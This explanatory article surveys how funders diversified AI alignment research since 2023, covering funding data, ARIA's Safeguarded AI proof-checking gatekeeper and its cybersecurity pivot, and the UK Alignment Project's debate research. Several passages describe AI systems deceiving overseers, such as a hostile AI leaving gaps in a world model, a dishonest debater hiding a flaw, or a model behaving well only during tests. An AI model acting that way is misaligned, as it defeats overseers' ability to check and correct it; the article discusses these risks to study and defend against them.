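# Efforts by funders and programmes to diversify AI alignment research since 2023

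## What was alignment research concentrated on by 2023?

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. It is part of AI safety, which also covers misuse, security and policy. At first, a few small groups did alignment research, mostly as mathematics and philosophy. By 2023 most of it consisted of experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some governments and charities thought the field relied too heavily on one approach, and they began funding other kinds of work: mathematical theory, machine-checked proofs, and ideas from economics, physics and neuroscience.

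### Prosaic alignment, theory and agent foundations

Prosaic alignment assumes that advanced AI will resemble today's neural networks. AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?* defines it as assuming that developers will reach general intelligence without "any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence". If so, researchers can test their proposals on today's models. A typical question is whether a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels learns the task or copies the weaker model's mistakes. Researchers can get a first answer with only two existing models, using the weak one to represent human supervisors and the strong one to represent a future system they cannot fully check.

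Theoretical alignment is research whose main product is definitions, models, theorems or formal arguments. One example is work on debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Theorists ask whether the honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation even when the dishonest one has exponentially more. Google DeepMind researchers worked on this question in 2023 and wrote a proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. AISafety.info lists debate among the prosaic proposals, so debate can be classed as prosaic or theoretical, depending on whether researchers are running it on models or proving things about it.

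Agent foundations is the part of theory that studies the goals, beliefs and decisions of idealised agents, independent of any particular architecture. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes it as an attempt to formalise notions that remain fuzzy, such as intelligence, agency and optimisation. Researchers in the field ask, for example, under what conditions an agent's original goals would carry over if it rewrote itself or built a more capable successor. An answer would cover any agent that fits the definition, whether or not it is a neural network. Supporters of this work want grounds for confidence in situations too new or too dangerous for trial and error. However, a theorem about an ideal agent applies to a real model only once someone has shown that the model meets the theorem's premises.

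### Why experiments took over

Alignment research was once almost entirely theoretical because there was little to experiment on. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), a catalogue of who was working on what, says of theory, "This used to be all we could do." Capable chat models made more experiments possible. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted 160 AI safety papers at ten leading conferences in 2023 and 580 in 2024. They link the growth of several experimental topics, including red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures), to the release of chat models.

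Experiments also quickly produced results that were useful to AI companies as well as safety researchers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers they would rate highly. Researchers developed the method for safety, but it also made chatbots more helpful, so AI companies had a commercial reason to hire people who could do it. Delaney and colleagues found hardly any similar incentives for "safety by design", their heading for agent foundations, formal proofs of safety and other alternatives to current training methods. Such work draws little public attention, regulators can't easily require it, and it is unlikely to improve the next product.

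Outside the companies, a few donors decided most of what got funded. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a post first written in 2023, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, spent about $30 million. A third large donor, the FTX Future Fund, awarded roughly $32 million for AI safety between February and August 2022, including $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell, but collapsed when its parent company went bankrupt that November.

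The shift was visible at the first *San Francisco Alignment Workshop* (2023), where 80 leading machine-learning researchers met and the organisers identified model evaluations, interpretability, robustness and governance as the key issues. Later that year, *Appendices to the live agendas* listed logical inductors, a theory of how an ideal reasoner should assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, among the ideas that seemed to be dead, along with some experimental ideas. Nobody has measured how much of the shift came from better models and how much from jobs or donors, and these causes reinforced one another.

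### Money, people and papers

A field is concentrated when a large share of its money, people or papers goes to a few approaches. These three measures can give quite different results.

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a late-2024 post on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research appears, gives a rough breakdown of funding by research area. It covers the grants that Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) listed under risks from advanced AI, excluding policy grants. Technical grants for 2024 came to $28 million, and 68% of that went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what models can do and how they behave.

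The grants were categorised in a few hours, mostly by name, and the post includes a warning that there are definite errors. The total was also too low, because two months of the year remained, some approved grants were not yet on the website, and Open Philanthropy paid for much of its training and recruitment of researchers through a separate programme. Most of the evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals on language-model benchmarks, so the 68% partly reflects the timing of that call's payments. Excluding evaluations, the post's figures show spending falling from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024. Misclassified grants cannot explain a drop that large, although Open Philanthropy's yearly totals always vary a lot because it often books several years' support at once.

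*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, updated in January 2025, gives a much higher figure for Open Philanthropy in the same year, $63.6 million of the $111.2 million from all the sources it covers. It includes the full year and a broader range of safety work. The total leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which the overview very roughly estimates at $32 million a year by multiplying guessed team sizes by guessed costs per employee. Including that spending would cut Open Philanthropy's share from 57% to about 44%. Double counting is another risk. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* warns that the same dollar can appear twice in its own tables, once when a big donor gives it to a smaller fund and again when that fund passes it on.

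Even complete funding records would be a misleading measure of how researchers divided their attention, because theory costs far less per person than experiments. The *Shallow review* put OpenAI's Superalignment team at about 30 people with roughly $100 million of computing, and a two-person project on formal definitions of disempowerment at $60,300, a difference of about a hundred times per person. At those rates, a field that split its researchers evenly between the two kinds of work would still spend nearly all its money on experiments.

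Headcounts avoid this problem. The *Shallow review* offers some for 2023, several of them marked as guesses:

| Approach | Estimated full-time staff, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Training models to give better outputs | about 1,000 |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out what a network computes) | about 80 |
| Capability evaluations | about 63 |
| Causal models of agents and their incentives | 4–8 |
| Formal verification of AI plans against a world model | about 5 |
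| Mathematical theory of learning agents | 2 |
| Natural abstractions (whether different minds form the same concepts) | about 2 |

The figure of a thousand in the top row is the least reliable. It consists largely of company staff whose work the review calls "not really an agenda", and their employers would want much of that work done for the sake of the product. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) used a stricter test, full-time work on technical safety, and found only about 600 people in the whole field two years later, including 15 at OpenAI. It listed 8 people across the active agent-foundations groups and 4 at the Alignment Research Center, which it classed as theory, together 2% of the total.

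But this list gives each organisation only one label. Timaeus is labelled interpretability, although it applies singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how the geometry of a model's parameter space shapes what it learns. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is counted as one person, although it had committed £59 million to a programme that pays researchers elsewhere. The author estimated each organisation's size from team pages, LinkedIn and published output, then made what the post calls an intuitive guess. Theory's true share is probably above 2%, but it would be large only if a great many organisations were mislabelled.

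Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 69 were about human feedback, mechanistic interpretability, robustness or safety evaluations, and two were about safety by design. Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, checked the list and commented under Stein-Perlman's LessWrong post *IAPS* (2024) that it missed about half of the interpretability team's output. Including those papers would make the share of experimental work even larger. The sample also excludes research the companies did not publish.

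Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by title and abstract. The number of agent foundations papers barely changed, from about six in 2020 to about eight in 2025, but their share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because the total grew from 34 to 1,282. The count excludes workshop papers and the forums where many theorists publish. Silva and Oduro also classify much work on verification as reliability rather than safety. Arb Research, the group behind the 2025 edition of the *Shallow review*, acknowledges a similar bias in its catalogue. The group tries to include early, hard-to-explain work but mostly ends up listing problems that researchers can already write papers about.

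### What "diversify" can mean

People who call for a more diverse field may want different things. Some want more theory, meaning more researchers who produce proofs and definitions. Others want more disciplines. The 2023 appendices already described approaches from neuroscience and biology as "cool but neglected", and the field had weak links even to AI ethics, its nearest neighbour. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers and found that AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly stayed within their own groups, with 83.1% homophily (the tendency of like to link with like).

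A third demand is for research that starts from different assumptions about what future AI will look like. Arb Research lists five assumptions behind the standard method of repeatedly adjusting a model's outputs: language models may scale all the way to general intelligence, change comes smoothly, useful capabilities are harder to get than alignment, models do not develop inner goals of their own, and they learn to categorise the world roughly as humans do. Work on AI modelled closely on the human brain drops the assumption about language models, and work on agents that conceal their aims drops the one about inner goals.

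Some people want more independent funders, so that one foundation does not decide what the field works on. The number of funds overstates the number of independent funders. For example, about half the money of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, came from Open Philanthropy.

A grant can diversify alignment research in one way without diversifying it in others. An economist who runs bargaining experiments on chatbots brings in another discipline but doesn't change the assumptions about future AI. A theorem about how current networks learn adds theoretical work based on the same assumptions. A new foundation that pays for more benchmarks adds independence but little else.

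### Whether to spread the bets

One argument for diversifying is that if one of those shared assumptions is false, all the methods that depend on it fail together. Testing may not reveal the failure in time, because passing a limited set of tests is weak evidence of how a system will behave in all the situations it will meet, and weaker still if the system can behave well on purpose during tests. Delaney and colleagues add that companies will fund human-feedback research anyway, so a charity that funds more of it risks duplicating their effort, whereas approaches with no commercial appeal may progress slowly unless someone else funds them. Theoretical research can be worth funding even if it is not likely to succeed, provided it would work in the cases where everything else fails.

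Those who favour concentrating research reply that language models are the systems people are deploying, and that experiments on them can prove a researcher wrong. Agent foundations had already received years of effort, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long the main centre for this work, left the area in 2024 because it doubted that results would come in time. The *Brief analysis* criticised evaluations for showing when dangerous systems have arrived but not preventing them. Open Philanthropy's side answered that evidence of what models can do persuades people to invest in safeguards.

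There is also a shortage of projects to fund. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, blamed its limited technical spending mainly on a lack of staff, but he was also surprised by how few excellent, ready-to-start proposals it received. A commenter on the *Shallow review* doubted that alignment lacked diversity. The commenter argued that the field already had plenty of different perspectives, but that the people who held them were not converging and often could not tell whether they disagreed, a problem that more schools of thought would do little to solve.

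The objection about convergence seems the strongest of these because it would hold even if money and good proposals were plentiful. The claim that current models matter most supports having most of the field's researchers work on experiments, as most already did, but it is a weaker argument against more theory than it seems. If about 2% of researchers work on theory, doubling that number would take about one researcher in fifty away from experiments, and fewer if the newcomers were mathematicians who would not otherwise have worked on AI safety.

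## What did ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme fund, and why did it change course?

Safeguarded AI is a UK government programme on using mathematical proof to keep AI systems within agreed limits. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, launched it in 2024 under David "davidad" Dalrymple. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) gives the budget as £59 million over four years. By mid-2026 ARIA had cancelled plans worth £26.4 million, about 45% of the budget, and shifted the programme towards cybersecurity.

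### The gatekeeper design

In the programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) argued that a model that passes its tests may still fail on prompts nobody tried, or inside software that users build around it. Dalrymple wanted a stronger assurance than testing gives, that the probability of an unsafe outcome stays below a stated number for every one of an infinite family of starting conditions.

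His design has five steps:

1. Experts and AI assistants write a world model, a mathematical description of the part of the world in which the AI will act. People audit it, because everything later depends on it.
2. They write a safety specification, which defines harm in the terms of the world model and limits its probability.
3. Developers train a controller for the task from a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models). Another AI looks for a proof that the controller's actions will meet the specification, and delivers it as a certificate, detailed enough for a simple program to check.
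4. A verifier, simple enough for people to prove correct, checks the certificate.
5. The gatekeeper lets the controller act only if the certificate passes. Otherwise a more cautious backup controller takes over.

Nobody has to trust the AI that looks for proofs, since a faulty proof fails the check. This is the main difference from prosaic alignment, where researchers try to train a model to behave well or find out whether it does. A gatekeeper would work the same way with a hostile AI as with a well-meaning one, provided the world model, specification and verifier were sound. Auditors would still need to check the world model for gaps, because a hostile AI that helped to write it could leave some.

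### An illustrative example

Suppose a company wants an AI to run the batteries and power stations on a regional grid. (This case and its numbers are imaginary.) The world model gives probabilities for demand, wind and equipment faults. It gives only a range for things that can't sensibly be assigned a probability, such as how a new type of battery will react to a voltage dip.

The specification allows the AI to cause a blackout on at most one day in 100,000. Dalrymple's thesis counts a harm against the AI if it would not have happened had the AI done nothing, which here means leaving the present control system in charge. In symbols, for every way *u* of settling the unknowns that have no probability,

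P_u(blackout with the AI, no blackout without it) ≤ 0.00001.

An AI could halve the number of blackouts and still fail this condition. Suppose the present system has blackouts on ten days in 100,000, and the AI would prevent eight of those but cause three new ones. The region would then have five blackouts instead of ten, but the AI would fail because the condition allows only one new blackout. Whoever writes the specification has to decide whether people would want such an AI to be rejected.

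One kind of certificate that could prove the bound is a supermartingale, a danger score that does not rise on average. The model runs two copies of the grid through the same weather and faults, one with the AI and one without. The score is never negative, and if the AI's grid blacks out while the other still has power, it reaches at least 1 and stays at that value. The proof must show that, from every state in the model and for every *u*, the expected score after the next step is no higher than the current score. The average score at the end of the day therefore cannot exceed the starting score. If the AI has a probability *p* of causing a blackout, that average is at least *p*, so *p* cannot exceed the starting score either. A starting score of 0.00001 gives the required bound.

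Finding such a score for a grid with thousands of parts, controlled by a neural network, could take an enormous search, which Dalrymple wanted AI to do. The verifier only has to confirm that the score meets the conditions. Once the controller is running, a monitor compares meter readings with the world model. If a storm produces readings that the model had ruled out, the proof no longer applies to the grid, and the backup controller takes over.

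### Objections and replies

The wider family of such methods is called guaranteed safe AI, after *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a May 2024 paper by Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others. Dalrymple acknowledged that most people thought its standard was impossible to meet, or too slow and costly to be worth meeting.

Much of the doubt is about the world model. A proof about a model applies to the world only if the model leaves out nothing that matters, and nobody can write down everything that matters. Dalrymple agreed that people could not hard-code a description of the world. He proposed building only a language for such descriptions, in which AI assistants and experts would write a separate model for each task, using ranges in place of probabilities where nobody knew the odds. He also wanted to start in fields where scientists already agree on how things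 work and small differences in starting conditions do not greatly change the outcome.

That choice of fields is his best reply, though it excludes many of the dangers that alignment researchers worry about. Power grids and supply chains plausibly qualify, but a general assistant that talks to millions of people does not, because there is no agreed scientific model of how its words will affect them.

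A correct proof can also miss the danger. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a later call for cybersecurity projects, concedes that a specification may be incomplete, that the list of threats may omit real routes of attack, and that the hardware and software beneath the verified part may not behave as the proof assumes. ARIA's answer is to hire attackers to test every verified system. That seems right, but it means testing is still necessary, mainly of the specification and its assumptions.

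"Guarantee" can also mean several things. The May 2024 paper ranks verification methods by strength, and Dalrymple's thesis used its scale. The strongest methods give a sound upper limit on the probability of harm, with a proof certificate. Weaker ones give estimates that would become correct given unlimited computation, combined with a search for the worst case. Dalrymple at first wanted only sound limits but widened the programme in 2024 to accept the weaker kind. This made success more likely but made ARIA's frequent comparison with aircraft and nuclear power stations less exact.

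Finally, companies might ignore a safe system if an unsafe one earned more. Dalrymple answered with a simple game-theoretic model. In it, AI developers could rationally agree to use superhuman AI only inside guaranteed systems if the route to safety took less than 15 years and yielded more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. Each developer would then do best by keeping to the agreement as long as the others did. He put the prevailing belief at 30 years and 3%, and hoped a successful programme would move it to 13 years and 6%. These figures were illustrative assumptions, and the argument depended on governments and companies paying attention and being willing to change their minds.

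Some alignment researchers welcomed the plan because it was so unlike their field's work. The Alignment Forum post *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture* called it the most credible alternative to scaled transformers (the networks behind language models), partly because ambitious attempts to interpret language models seemed unlikely to succeed. However, the design needed language models to write the world models and find the proofs, and that dependence later changed the programme.

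### Where the money went

ARIA split the programme into separate calls for proposals. The sums below come from ARIA documents, including ARIA (2024) for applications and ARIA (2025) for the machine-learning planning stage, and from notices on Innovate UK Business Connect (*Safeguarded AI*) and Find a Tender, which list UK public funding.

| Part | Sum announced | What ARIA wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
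| Theory | £3.5m | Languages for world models, specifications and certificates | 22 projects |
| Infrastructure and interfaces | £14.2m | Software for storing, checking and reviewing proofs | Under way, with more money since |
| Sociotechnical work | £3.4m | Ways to decide acceptable risk and govern the tools | Six teams |
| Machine learning, planning | £1m | Full proposals from up to five teams | Finished in 2025 |
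| Machine learning, main award | £18m | One organisation to train the AI components | ARIA cancelled it in 2025 |
| Applications, first phase | £5.4m | Early models for real industries | Nine teams |
| Applications, second phase | £8.4m | Working products or pilots | ARIA cancelled it in 2026 |

The theory grants were small, averaging about £160,000 across the 22 projects that shared the £3.5 million, but the amounts varied widely. The University of Oxford's *ARIA-funded research projects set to facilitate advancements in AI* lists three grants, of £682,000, £234,000 and £85,000, and ARIA paid one individual £51,560 for a year's work (ARIA, 2024).

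ARIA asked the theorists to jointly produce what its *Safeguarded AI* page describes as a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages. Many of the theorists work in category theory, the mathematics of how structures relate and combine. The idea is that circuit diagrams, chemical-style reaction networks and flow charts of computer programs all consist of parts joined by rules, so one general theory could cover them. Engineers could then join a model of a turbine to a model of a grid, and ideally join the safety proofs as well. Sam Staton at Oxford received the £682,000 to develop a version of category theory for probability. Other teams worked on logics for reasoning about probabilistic programs, or on training neural networks to produce certificates like the danger score in the grid example.

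One theory project came from within alignment research. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, received a grant for "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety". Her work also shows why Dalrymple thought these fields belonged together. A world model can handle both known odds and ignorance by using a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. In the opening list of problems for the theorists, Dalrymple noted that Kosoy and Alexander Appel had arrived at much the same mathematical object through AI safety as programming-language researchers had for their own reasons. Dalrymple asked whether someone could unify the two.

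The infrastructure teams were to turn the theory into something like a database for proofs, where many AI agents could work on copies of the same model and the system would reject any entry without a valid proof. The interface teams were to help people read and question specifications, because a specification gives people little reason for trust if nobody understands it.

The six sociotechnical teams studied who decides what counts as safe. Their projects, described on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, took the programme far from computer science. Markus Brill at Warwick used social choice theory, the mathematics of voting, to study how to combine many people's safety preferences. Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI worked on AI systems that follow the law. Others worked on public deliberation, governing AI laboratories, formal models of society, and proving that a system is safe without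 revealing its private details.

ARIA planned for ten applications teams, and University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported nine when the grants began. One was the start-up HASH, which interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how medicines reach patients. Its work fits the original plan well because the domain is valuable, people understand it, and mistakes are serious enough that firms hesitate to use AI.

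### The machine-learning team that ARIA never chose

The £18 million award was meant to fund the AI inside the gatekeeper. One organisation would fine-tune frontier models to write world models, reason consistently about them, find safety proofs, and train controllers that are easy to verify. Dalrymple wanted this work done in secret. A method that makes AI meet any specification will also make it meet a harmful one, so he thought misuse was a real risk if the research succeeded.

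As a result, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a funding call issued that June, focused more on governance than on science, allowing applicants up to 10 pages for the technical questions and up to 40 for the organisational ones. Universities and for-profit companies could not host the work directly, though either could set up a separate non-profit to do so. Applicants also had to find at least £3.6 million in conditional funding from elsewhere. ARIA had already paid a few teams to spend three and a half months preparing.

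ARIA then stopped the call for applications. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, Dalrymple said he had told colleagues that he would probably choose nobody. General-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, and he now thought they would soon have many of the needed abilities without ARIA's help. He said the last four or five frontier models had all beaten his forecasts in tests by the evaluation group METR. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and Ilan Gur, then the chief executive, agreed. By Dalrymple's account, this happened shortly before the 1 October application deadline, so ARIA probably made the decision about two months before the interview appeared.

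The reasoning is persuasive for proof-finding and for writing formal models, which AI companies have their own reasons to improve. It is less persuasive for the rest of the agenda, since no company had an obvious reason to develop controllers designed for easy verification. ARIA also gave up the non-profit, which was to have strong security and a duty to the public, and a better general model does not create such an institution.

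The episode also shows how much power an ARIA programme director has. ARIA has a high degree of legal independence in how it distributes money, and it gives much of that independence to its directors. Each director designs a programme, oversees the review of proposals and selects projects with the whole portfolio in mind. Outside experts give their views, but the director makes the choices and has to justify them only internally. Directors keep control after the award. Dalrymple told theorists in his thesis to expect their problems to change every quarter or even every month.

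This freedom let ARIA fund category theory for AI safety, and it let Dalrymple drop an £18 million plan in a few conversations. But some applicants had already spent months designing an organisation and seeking outside donors for the cancelled competition.

### From gatekeepers to resilience

In early 2026 Dalrymple became an adviser and Nora Ammann took over as director. Ammann had helped run the programme from the start and had earlier founded an organisation that brings physicists and neuroscientists into AI research. ARIA also cancelled the second phase of applications, which was to provide £8.4 million for products in fields such as energy and medicine, although existing teams could finish their work.

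The original plan assumed that developers might keep the most dangerous models out of open circulation. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA says it changed course because it had come to consider that assumption false. The gatekeeper plan depended on the assumption, because a gatekeeper can limit what a model does if the model stays in a secure facility and reaches the public only through verified products. If anyone can download a similarly dangerous model, a gatekeeper on one copy does nothing about the others, and the remaining option is to make the targets harder to attack.

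Ammann drew the same conclusion in *Safeguarded AI*, the new thesis of May 2026. She judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, which removed the last step of Dalrymple's game-theoretic argument. She made society's resilience to AI the programme's new aim and moved the £18 million for machine learning into tools. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The plans for the tools have become more ambitious. Ammann compares the goal to the relational model that Edgar Codd proposed in 1970, which most business databases still use. Her version would hold uncertain knowledge about the world in a form that AI agents can search and extend, with checked proofs attached. People would concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, which no proof can check for them. She also wants software that helps a small human team follow and direct a large group of AI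 agents. This is a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

Cybersecurity comes first among the applications because software is easier to model than hospitals or weather, feedback is quick, and AI is making attacks easier. DARPA, the US military research agency, also set a precedent roughly a decade ago with a project called HACMS, in which formally verified software withstood expert attacks on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led that project, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026, according to ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26*. Dalrymple had proposed a verified firewall as the programme's showpiece before she arrived.

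### The cybersecurity call

On 20 May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for security software with machine-checked proofs. It planned to fund three to six "blue teams" to build the software, at about £2.5–3.5 million each, and one independent "red team" to attack it, at £2–3 million. In each eight-week round, a blue team builds and verifies for six weeks, the red team attacks for one, and the blue team spends the last week studying the results and agreeing a new target with ARIA. The red team can watch the whole process, so it starts with more knowledge than most real attackers would have.

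The main reason for using AI here is that formal verification takes so much labour. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system core of about 9,300 lines, took some 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. AI can do much of the proof search, and a small checker can reject its mistakes. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark in which off-the-shelf language models, given only specifications, wrote verified programs for 82% of tasks in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, but only 27% in Lean. The benchmark supplied the specifications, and most of its tasks were much smaller than an operating system.

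One target ARIA suggested is the software that decides which devices may join a network using WireGuard, a widely used method of encrypting connections between computers. A team could prove that only authorised devices can reach a protected machine, and that this remains true whenever someone adds a device, changes a key or withdraws access. The proof would assume that the encryption and the system that issues identities work correctly. It would not rule out an attacker tricking an employee into enrolling the wrong laptop. ARIA estimates that only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that do not rely on phishing, other deception or a compromised supplier.

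ARIA's announced funding adds up to more than the £59 million it still gives as the programme's total. The theory, software, sociotechnical, planning and first applications calls came to £27.5 million, and the new £18 million for tools and £20 million for cybersecurity bring the sum to £65.5 million. Some calls may have cost less than ARIA announced, or the money for tools and cybersecurity may overlap.

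### Awards and results so far

ARIA had planned to notify the first cybersecurity applicants by 31 July 2026 and start work on 1 September. In early December it was still promising on its *Safeguarded AI* page to announce the winners "in the coming months", though it may have chosen teams without naming them. The call for blue teams is now rolling, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* listing gave 30 November as the notification date for the next group of applicants. Since the programme ends in late 2027, a team that starts in early 2027 would have time for only about five rounds.

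Some earlier grantees have received much more money. Topos Research UK, which runs a theory project on combining models of systems, began with about £475,000. ARIA raised that to £1.07 million in January 2026 (ARIA, 2026) and to £1.93 million in May. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) also shows HASH's contract growing from £0.8 million to £6.5 million, and the contract of Galois, a company specialising in formal methods, growing from £0.2 million to £3.4 million. The list of increases does not name the programme behind each contract, so some of this money may be for other work.

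Technical results so far are mostly pieces of the toolkit. In April 2026, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who both hold theory grants, published a paper on Lyapunov functions, which are quantities that fall as a system runs and so prove that it settles down. They studied how to assemble such a function for a whole system from those of its parts. This is a useful step, because verification would quickly become impractical if proofs about large systems had to start from scratch, but it is still far from a certified power grid. Ammann's thesis reports no deployed system or finished toolkit, which is unsurprising because the original timetable gave the theorists until September 2026 to hand over a full specification and the software teams another year to finish.

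By August 2026, 15 of the 22 theory projects were active and seven, including Kosoy's, had closed, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on the theorists. The closed projects did not necessarily fail, since some of the grants were short.

### Is it still alignment research?

The programme arguably widened the field. It funded 22 theory projects, mostly by researchers from outside AI safety, which had few theorists of its own, and it drew in lawyers and voting theorists. Its approach also doesn't assume, as much prosaic alignment work does, that the AI has no hidden aims, because a checked proof is valid whatever the aims of the AI that found it. This holds whether the tools verify a firewall or a power grid, and people will need some way to check the work of AI agents that produce more than anyone can read.

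On the other hand, ARIA has given up the aim that tied these projects to alignment. Dalrymple wanted to persuade the world to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Ammann wants verified software to protect society from AI that others have already released. A secure network boundary may stop a hostile AI, but it does not make any AI do what its users intend. Her thesis treats alignment largely as an outside condition: how much help AI agents can give depends on how aligned they are, so the programme will keep watching whether other people's alignment methods hold up. ARIA has even moved the programme from a research area called Mathematics for Safe AI to one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. (It supports alignment research more directly through the Alignment Project, a separate fund.)

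Safeguarded AI is now best described as a formal-methods programme with a smaller strand of theory that alignment researchers can use. The theory call was about 6% of the £59 million, and the cybersecurity call is nearly six times that size. ARIA judges the blue teams partly on whether anyone will use their software, and it will not consider cybersecurity proposals that offer only tools. The programme still adds variety to a field in which hardly anyone had been working on formal verification.

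The programme could return to its original problem. Ammann still lists power grids and medical devices as later applications, including systems controlled by neural networks, and she has left open whether to hold another applications call in 2027. ARIA has also planned a £10 million rolling call, shared with a sister programme, Scaling Trust, for projects of up to four years. Those projects could continue the work after 2027, although ARIA's notice does not commit it to spending the money.

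## What did the UK's Alignment Project ask for and fund?

The Alignment Project is an international fund that offers grants of up to £1 million for alignment research. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, launched it in July 2025. ARIA, one of the fund's backers, had paid teams in its Safeguarded AI programme to carry out parts of one director's design. AISI instead published a long list of open questions from several disciplines and let researchers propose their own projects. It chose 60 projects and promised a second round for summer 2026, but by August 2026 it no longer expected to hold one that year.

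### Who pays for it

The fund started with just over £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when UK AISI announced the first awards in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The first backers included Canada's AI Safety Institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, the public research funder UK Research and Innovation, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and several smaller funds joined later. Grantees can also get cloud computing, credits for using commercial models, and advice from AISI's own alignment researchers.

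The Alignment Project's first £15 million, worth about $20 million, was a lot of money for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's spending on technical alignment and oversight in the previous year at about $12 million.

### An agenda sorted by discipline

UK AISI wanted applicants who had never worked on AI safety, so it sorted its questions by academic field. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* starts with information theory and cryptography, then covers computational complexity, then economics, and its later sections are more experimental. An economist could go straight to the economics questions without first learning how alignment researchers divide up their subject. AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates".

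That was their own judgement, though it is plausible for the theoretical sections. The agenda always included practical work too. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals: designing AI systems that do not attempt harmful actions, and stopping harmful actions by systems that do attempt them. The fund also supports work on the second goal, which researchers call AI control.

AISI acknowledged that some sections were more detailed than others because its staff and collaborators had already worked on those problems. Debate between AI systems comes up repeatedly, and Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, was the lead author of the 2018 paper that proposed it. Agent foundations gets much less space. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* has an entry for "moonshots" that might define new paradigms, with suggested reading that includes work by Vanessa Kosoy, but no list of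 problems. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* has a more specific opening, where AISI asks for guarantees about learning agents that could run on real hardware rather than ideal reasoners that no computer could implement.

### When can a weak judge supervise a strong debater?

Debate is meant to let developers reward an AI for good answers even when people can't tell which answers are good. Developers would train two AIs against each other, and a human judge would decide which had given the more truthful and useful information. They hope a false claim is easier to expose than to defend.

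Suppose an AI claims that a large program has no security holes. The claim depends on ten smaller claims, each of which depends on ten more, and so on for six levels. The bottom level has a million facts, too many for the judge to check. If the main claim is false, the opposing AI can point to a false claim at each level, so after six choices the judge has to check only one fact. With *b* claims under each claim and *d* levels, the judge follows *d* choices and checks one fact instead of checking *b*^*d* facts.

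Complexity theorists had for decades studied similar arrangements, in which a checker with little computing power questions a powerful adviser it does not trust. In 2018, Irving and his co-authors used the theorists' methods to show that a judge with limited time could settle any question in a class called PSPACE if the debaters were ideal. Most theorists believe that class is much larger than NP, the class of questions whose answers such a judge could check from one written proof.

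The opponent in the example has to know where the fault is, but real debaters are not ideal. A dishonest AI could construct an argument whose flaw neither side can find. The opponent would then have to guess which of a million facts is wrong, and the false claim would usually go unrefuted.

In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and a colleague proposed a version called prover-estimator debate to deal with this. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it disputes, and the debate continues on that claim. The estimator can express doubt without finding the flaw. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims all being true, the estimator can give each one 93%, which leaves the conclusion at about 48%. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it will struggle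 to pick a claim that proves the estimator wrong.

The same tactic can defeat an honest prover. If all ten claims are true, lowering the probability of each from 100% to 93% reduces the conclusion's probability from 100% to about 50%, and a judge may be unable to tell 93% from 100% on any single claim. The theorem therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small changes in the claims' probabilities do not change the conclusion's probability much.

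Independent evidence makes an argument stable, so small errors in judging each piece barely change the conclusion. If three independent tests are each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. Lowering each to 83% raises that chance only to about 0.5%. But if the three 90% tests share one hidden flaw, they provide no more evidence than a single test, and the chance that all are wrong is 10%. AISI made the independence of evidence a separate research topic because an AI could supply a lot of evidence that only looks independent. Adding human judges may not help much, since people tend to share the same biases.

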